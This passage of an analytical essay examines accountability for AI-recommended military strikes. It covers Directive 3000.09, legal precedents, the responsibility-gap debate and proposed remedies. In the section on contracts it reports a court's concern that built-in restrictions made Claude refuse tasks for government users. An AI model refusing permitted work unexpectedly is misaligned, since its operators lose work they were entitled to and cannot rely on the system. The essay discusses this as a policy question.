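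The directive does not define "appropriate", an omission that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised in both versions. The vagueness is deliberate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 US statement to the UN explaining that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. This argument has some merit. A Patriot crew may have one minute to decide, while staff may choose a bridge as a target a month ahead, so a ten-minute minimum per target would be deadly for the crew and far too lax for the staff. But the directive could list what a person must know before approving a target, such as the source and date of the record, without fixing a time. As it stands, an inquiry would have to decide for itself how much judgment was enough before it could find that an officer had used too little.

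The directive also doesn't require a "human in the loop", a point that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made about the earlier version. Yet the official who spoke to Lyngaas cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be how US forces work, but the directive allows senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

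Such a weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Among other things, these officials check that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its tests include realistic enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

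One exemption from the review covers weapons that defend a base or ship with people on it against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming missiles would probably qualify. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell how often the review blocks one.

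### Software that only recommends

Software that proposes targets can be exempt from the senior review in two ways. First, the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that ranks entries in a database is arguably not one. Second, if the software does count as part of a weapon system, that system is "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator selects the targets. The definition expressly includes software that draws an operator's attention to potential targets. Semi-autonomous weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing, training and legal review, but they do not need the senior officials' approval.

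In simplified form, the rule is:

autonomous(x) and not exempt(x) → O senior-review(x)

With Maven, a person selects a target and orders the attack, so the first condition is false and the obligation never arises. That inference is valid, but it depends on what counts as selecting. The term covers both an officer who studies one site for a week and one who clicks through 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, at 96 seconds each.

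One reason to draw the line at the final decision is that the person who makes it can stop an error. A definition that covered everything that influences a strike would also include maps and weather forecasts. But drawing the line there doesn't account for how much the person contributes.

A commander's responsibility for a strike is less clear than it looks. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and whether the commander is responsible if the drones' attacks then break the laws of war.

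On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it yearly after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable for the lawful use of AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) notes that this leaves accountability within the chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. The weakness is that the organisation that made a mistake also decides what to publish about it, as the families in Minab have found.

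### When a mistake is not a crime

The laws of war apply to people and states, whatever tools they use. Under the First Additional Protocol, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Courts judge these decisions by the information that was reasonably available at the time.

A US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the Norwegian region of Finnmark because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The judges convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one, because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the Minab inquiry would similarly consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence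 and on any AI output.

The law is therefore fairly lenient toward people who reason well from a false premise. It also gives armies an awkward incentive not to measure their software's error rate. A commander who relies on software known to have a high error rate looks unreasonable, but if nobody has measured the rate, it is harder to prove that the commander should have known better.

War crimes generally require intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. In October 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. US investigators concluded that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. The military disciplined 16 people but did not prosecute any of them.

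A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, if the commander knew or should have known about them. This doctrine does not fit software well, because a program cannot commit a crime. If no subordinate committed one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

States are easier to hold responsible in principle, because a state answers for its armed forces' unlawful acts even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. Making a state pay is harder, because one country's courts generally can't hear claims over another country's military operations, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The two countries settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8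 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

Relatives also sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, holding that US law bars such suits over combat in wartime. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), suppliers are also not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. An AI company might struggle to meet the first condition, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than a specification. But a court that followed *Koohi* would dismiss a suit by a family from Minab before considering that question.

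### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the limits of these laws. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". On his account, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. When a machine changes its behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its user can fully control or predict it, so there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

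Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires someone to be accountable for each death, and he considered three candidates and rejected each. The programmers can't predict the weapon's choices and may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for what it does.

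Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that societies already deal with this problem when they build bridges. Regulators set a tolerable level of risk, engineers build to it, and each is responsible for doing their part properly. If a bridge still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, but that does not make it wrong to build bridges. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

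The comparison with bridges is helpful but incomplete. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can vote for stricter standards, while those who live next to an enemy base bear the risk from an attacker's software and have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

Marcus Schulzke answered Sparrow differently in 2013, arguing that armed forces already divide responsibility along a chain of command and can do the same with autonomous weapons. Dividing it this way risks leaving each person with a very small share. An analyst may expect the database staff to act on a note, while the database staff expect the targeting officer to check a recent picture. The officer thinks the software has checked, and the supplier has never promised that the data are true. Each person's reliance on the next can be defensible even though nobody checks the building.

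Responsibility can be hard to assign even without machine learning. Matthias's argument does not apply to Patriot, because its criteria were fixed and written by people. Yet the RAF board found no fault with the crew that shot down the Tornado, and attributed the loss to eight factors. Sparrow's argument does not strictly apply to decision support either, because a person chooses the target. In practice, though, that person may have known too little to deserve much blame.

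How much this matters depends on why people want someone to be responsible. If the purpose is to compensate victims and make armed forces more careful, payments can achieve much of this. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. It would make sense to include harm from strikes on targets that a program only recommended, since a family's loss is the same whether a person or a program made the final selection. Sparrow's objection would remain, because even after a payment the family would have nobody who answers for the death.

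### The same trace for two officers

A rule trace could close part of the gap. Take School B again, the invented school that an old record lists as barracks. A trace of the strike might contain three entries:

| Entry | Established | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14. Record: barracks, entered in 2012 | Which premise was false and how old it was | Who should have updated it |
| 10:02:14. Rule: allow the strike unless the site is listed as protected | The software applied the rule as written | Who chose that default, and why |
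| 10:02:50. Major Lee approves | Who approved, after 36 seconds | Whether Lee could have known that the record was wrong |

Suppose that Major Ortiz, at another headquarters, also takes 36 seconds to approve a strike on a similar school. With one click, Lee could have opened last week's satellite picture, which showed a playground. Ortiz had no recent picture, and a training course had wrongly taught her that the software rejects outdated records. The two traces are identical apart from the name, so nobody could tell from them that Lee was careless while Ortiz was misled.

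To tell them apart, an inquiry needs to know what was on each screen, what else the officer could have opened, how many targets were waiting, and what the training covered. Software can log most of this, but the trace of a logical inference would not normally include it. A language model can also write reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons may not be what produced it, so an inquiry should treat them more cautiously than a rule trace.

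A trace ends with the approver's name, which can also encourage investigators to stop there. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe the opposite danger, that a machine becomes a "moral buffer" which lessens people's responsibility. In the same strike, Ortiz could feel less responsible beforehand and take all the blame afterwards.

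### An approval button is not control

Five witnesses discussed these problems on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that can hold hearings but not pass laws.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Joseph Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, proposed testing whether a system relies on statistical inference and whether people can audit it. This is a useful change from the directive's approach because it concerns how a system reaches its conclusion rather than who makes the final decision. The test would therefore apply to software that only recommends.

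A fixed rule against striking listed schools does well on both parts of the test, while a language model that proposes targets does badly. Other systems are harder to place. The rules that researchers extracted from data on the Islamic State are readable by anyone, but they are statistical and mostly rest on three weeks each. Patriot's criteria involved no learning, but they were secret, so only insiders could have audited them. An audit must happen before a strike to save anyone, though a later one may help an inquiry. The test also doesn't cover the data, so a simple, fully auditable rule would still allow the strike on School B. The test is therefore better at identifying systems that need more scrutiny than at clearing those that pass.

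Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not demonstrate control. Suppose, for example, that two of 100 recommended targets are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those two and approves 98. A reviewer who rejects two at random also approves 98, but has only a 1 in 4,950 chance of rejecting both wrong targets. Their approval rates are identical, so only a test with known errors, such as a practice list with mislabelled schools, could tell the reviewers apart.

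Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". Tan considers this phrase as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the phrase more precise in 2018 with two conditions. The system must respond to the morally relevant reasons and facts in a situation. At least one person who designs or uses the system must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

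The School B strike fails the first condition because the presence of children made no difference to the recommendation. It also fails the second if everyone shared Ortiz's mistaken belief that the software rejected old records. These conditions are hard to prove, so a court would need an easier test, such as whether the approver had an independent source of information, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse.

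Control also depends on people other than the approver. An officer with 36 seconds to decide relies on specialists having already looked for schools and hospitals. According to Bloomberg, the military skipped that step in Minab. Oliverio's article covers the Defense Department inspector general's May 2026 findings on civilian-harm mitigation.

### Laws, contracts and treaties

Most of the proposed remedies are about autonomous weapons, so they would do little about software that recommends a target for a person to approve.

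A legislative provision described in the policy database AGORA would require the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver of review under Directive 3000.09, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. This would be an easy way to learn how often the Pentagon waives its own review. But software that only recommends targets doesn't need the review, so its use would produce no waivers to report. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in July that senators were taking wider steps to restrict military AI, but important gaps in protecting civilians remained. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting, in *Questions for Congress*. Congress could start by requiring the Pentagon to report the error rates of software that recommends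 targets, including how often it fails to identify protected sites.

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

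According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from carrying out tasks for government users, and accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

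The majority's worry about unexpected refusals is reasonable, because nobody can list in advance every request that a trained model will refuse, whereas soldiers could test a written rule before an operation. But this is a reason to make limits explicit rather than to have none. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not, on its face, cover a target that Claude suggested and an officer approved. The June memorandum further weakens this remedy by directing agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A company is also poorly suited to upholding the laws of war, since neither voters nor victims can hold it to account for the limits it sets.

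Weapons reviews have the advantage of happening before anyone is in danger. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain that since 1974 the United States has reviewed whether new weapons could be used lawfully. This review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from technical testing. AI makes all three harder, because retraining a model on recent data can change its behaviour, and testing the new version may take longer than building the next one. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development.

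The proposal could catch problems while they are still easy to fix, but each company would decide whether to take the advice. A review of targeting software could also overlook the data, which change daily. In the School B case, a lawyer who approved the software in January would have had no reason to look up the school.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the laws of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the rest. It does not want to ban decision-support software, and accepts that it could give commanders better information about civilians. It says the software should assist human judgment without replacing it, that people must make the legal decisions themselves, and that the machine's speed should not determine how quickly they decide. The ICRC's position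 on decision support is the most relevant of the remedies, but armed forces are free to ignore it, and it is hard to verify that a person who had 36 seconds made a legal decision.

UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss them and set up a group of government experts in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN announced that it aimed to have a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 states in the General Assembly voted for more consultations and three voted against. Tan reports that by July 2026 the talks had still not met their main goals, partly because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

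Even a successful treaty might have little effect on a strike like the one in Minab. If the treaty defined autonomous weapons roughly as the Pentagon does, software that recommends targets would fall outside that definition too. The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution in December 2024 on military AI in general, which could cover such software, but it is not binding.

### What caution costs

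Armed forces have good reasons to resist tighter rules, most obviously that delay can kill. Hegseth said in a speech on 30 September that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he called for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons.

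For drone defences, this is often right. Suppose that a new anti-drone gun would save two lives a month at a base, and a full review takes six months. Waiting for the review would mean 12 deaths that the gun could have prevented. If the review has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would have killed 40 people, it saves two lives on average. A quick review with limited initial use would be better.

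Tighter rules on decision support could also harm the civilians they are meant to protect, because they would apply to software that searches for schools among proposed targets. If every update to that software needed approval from three senior officials, commanders might have to work without it for months. Opponents who care less about civilian deaths will not accept the same delays.

The case for speed is much weaker for fixed targets such as School B, which staff can check before a campaign starts. Hegseth's memo requires anyone who rejects a request to use a drone defence to sign an explanation. The Pentagon could usefully require the same of an officer who approves a strike on a building whose record nobody has confirmed for years.
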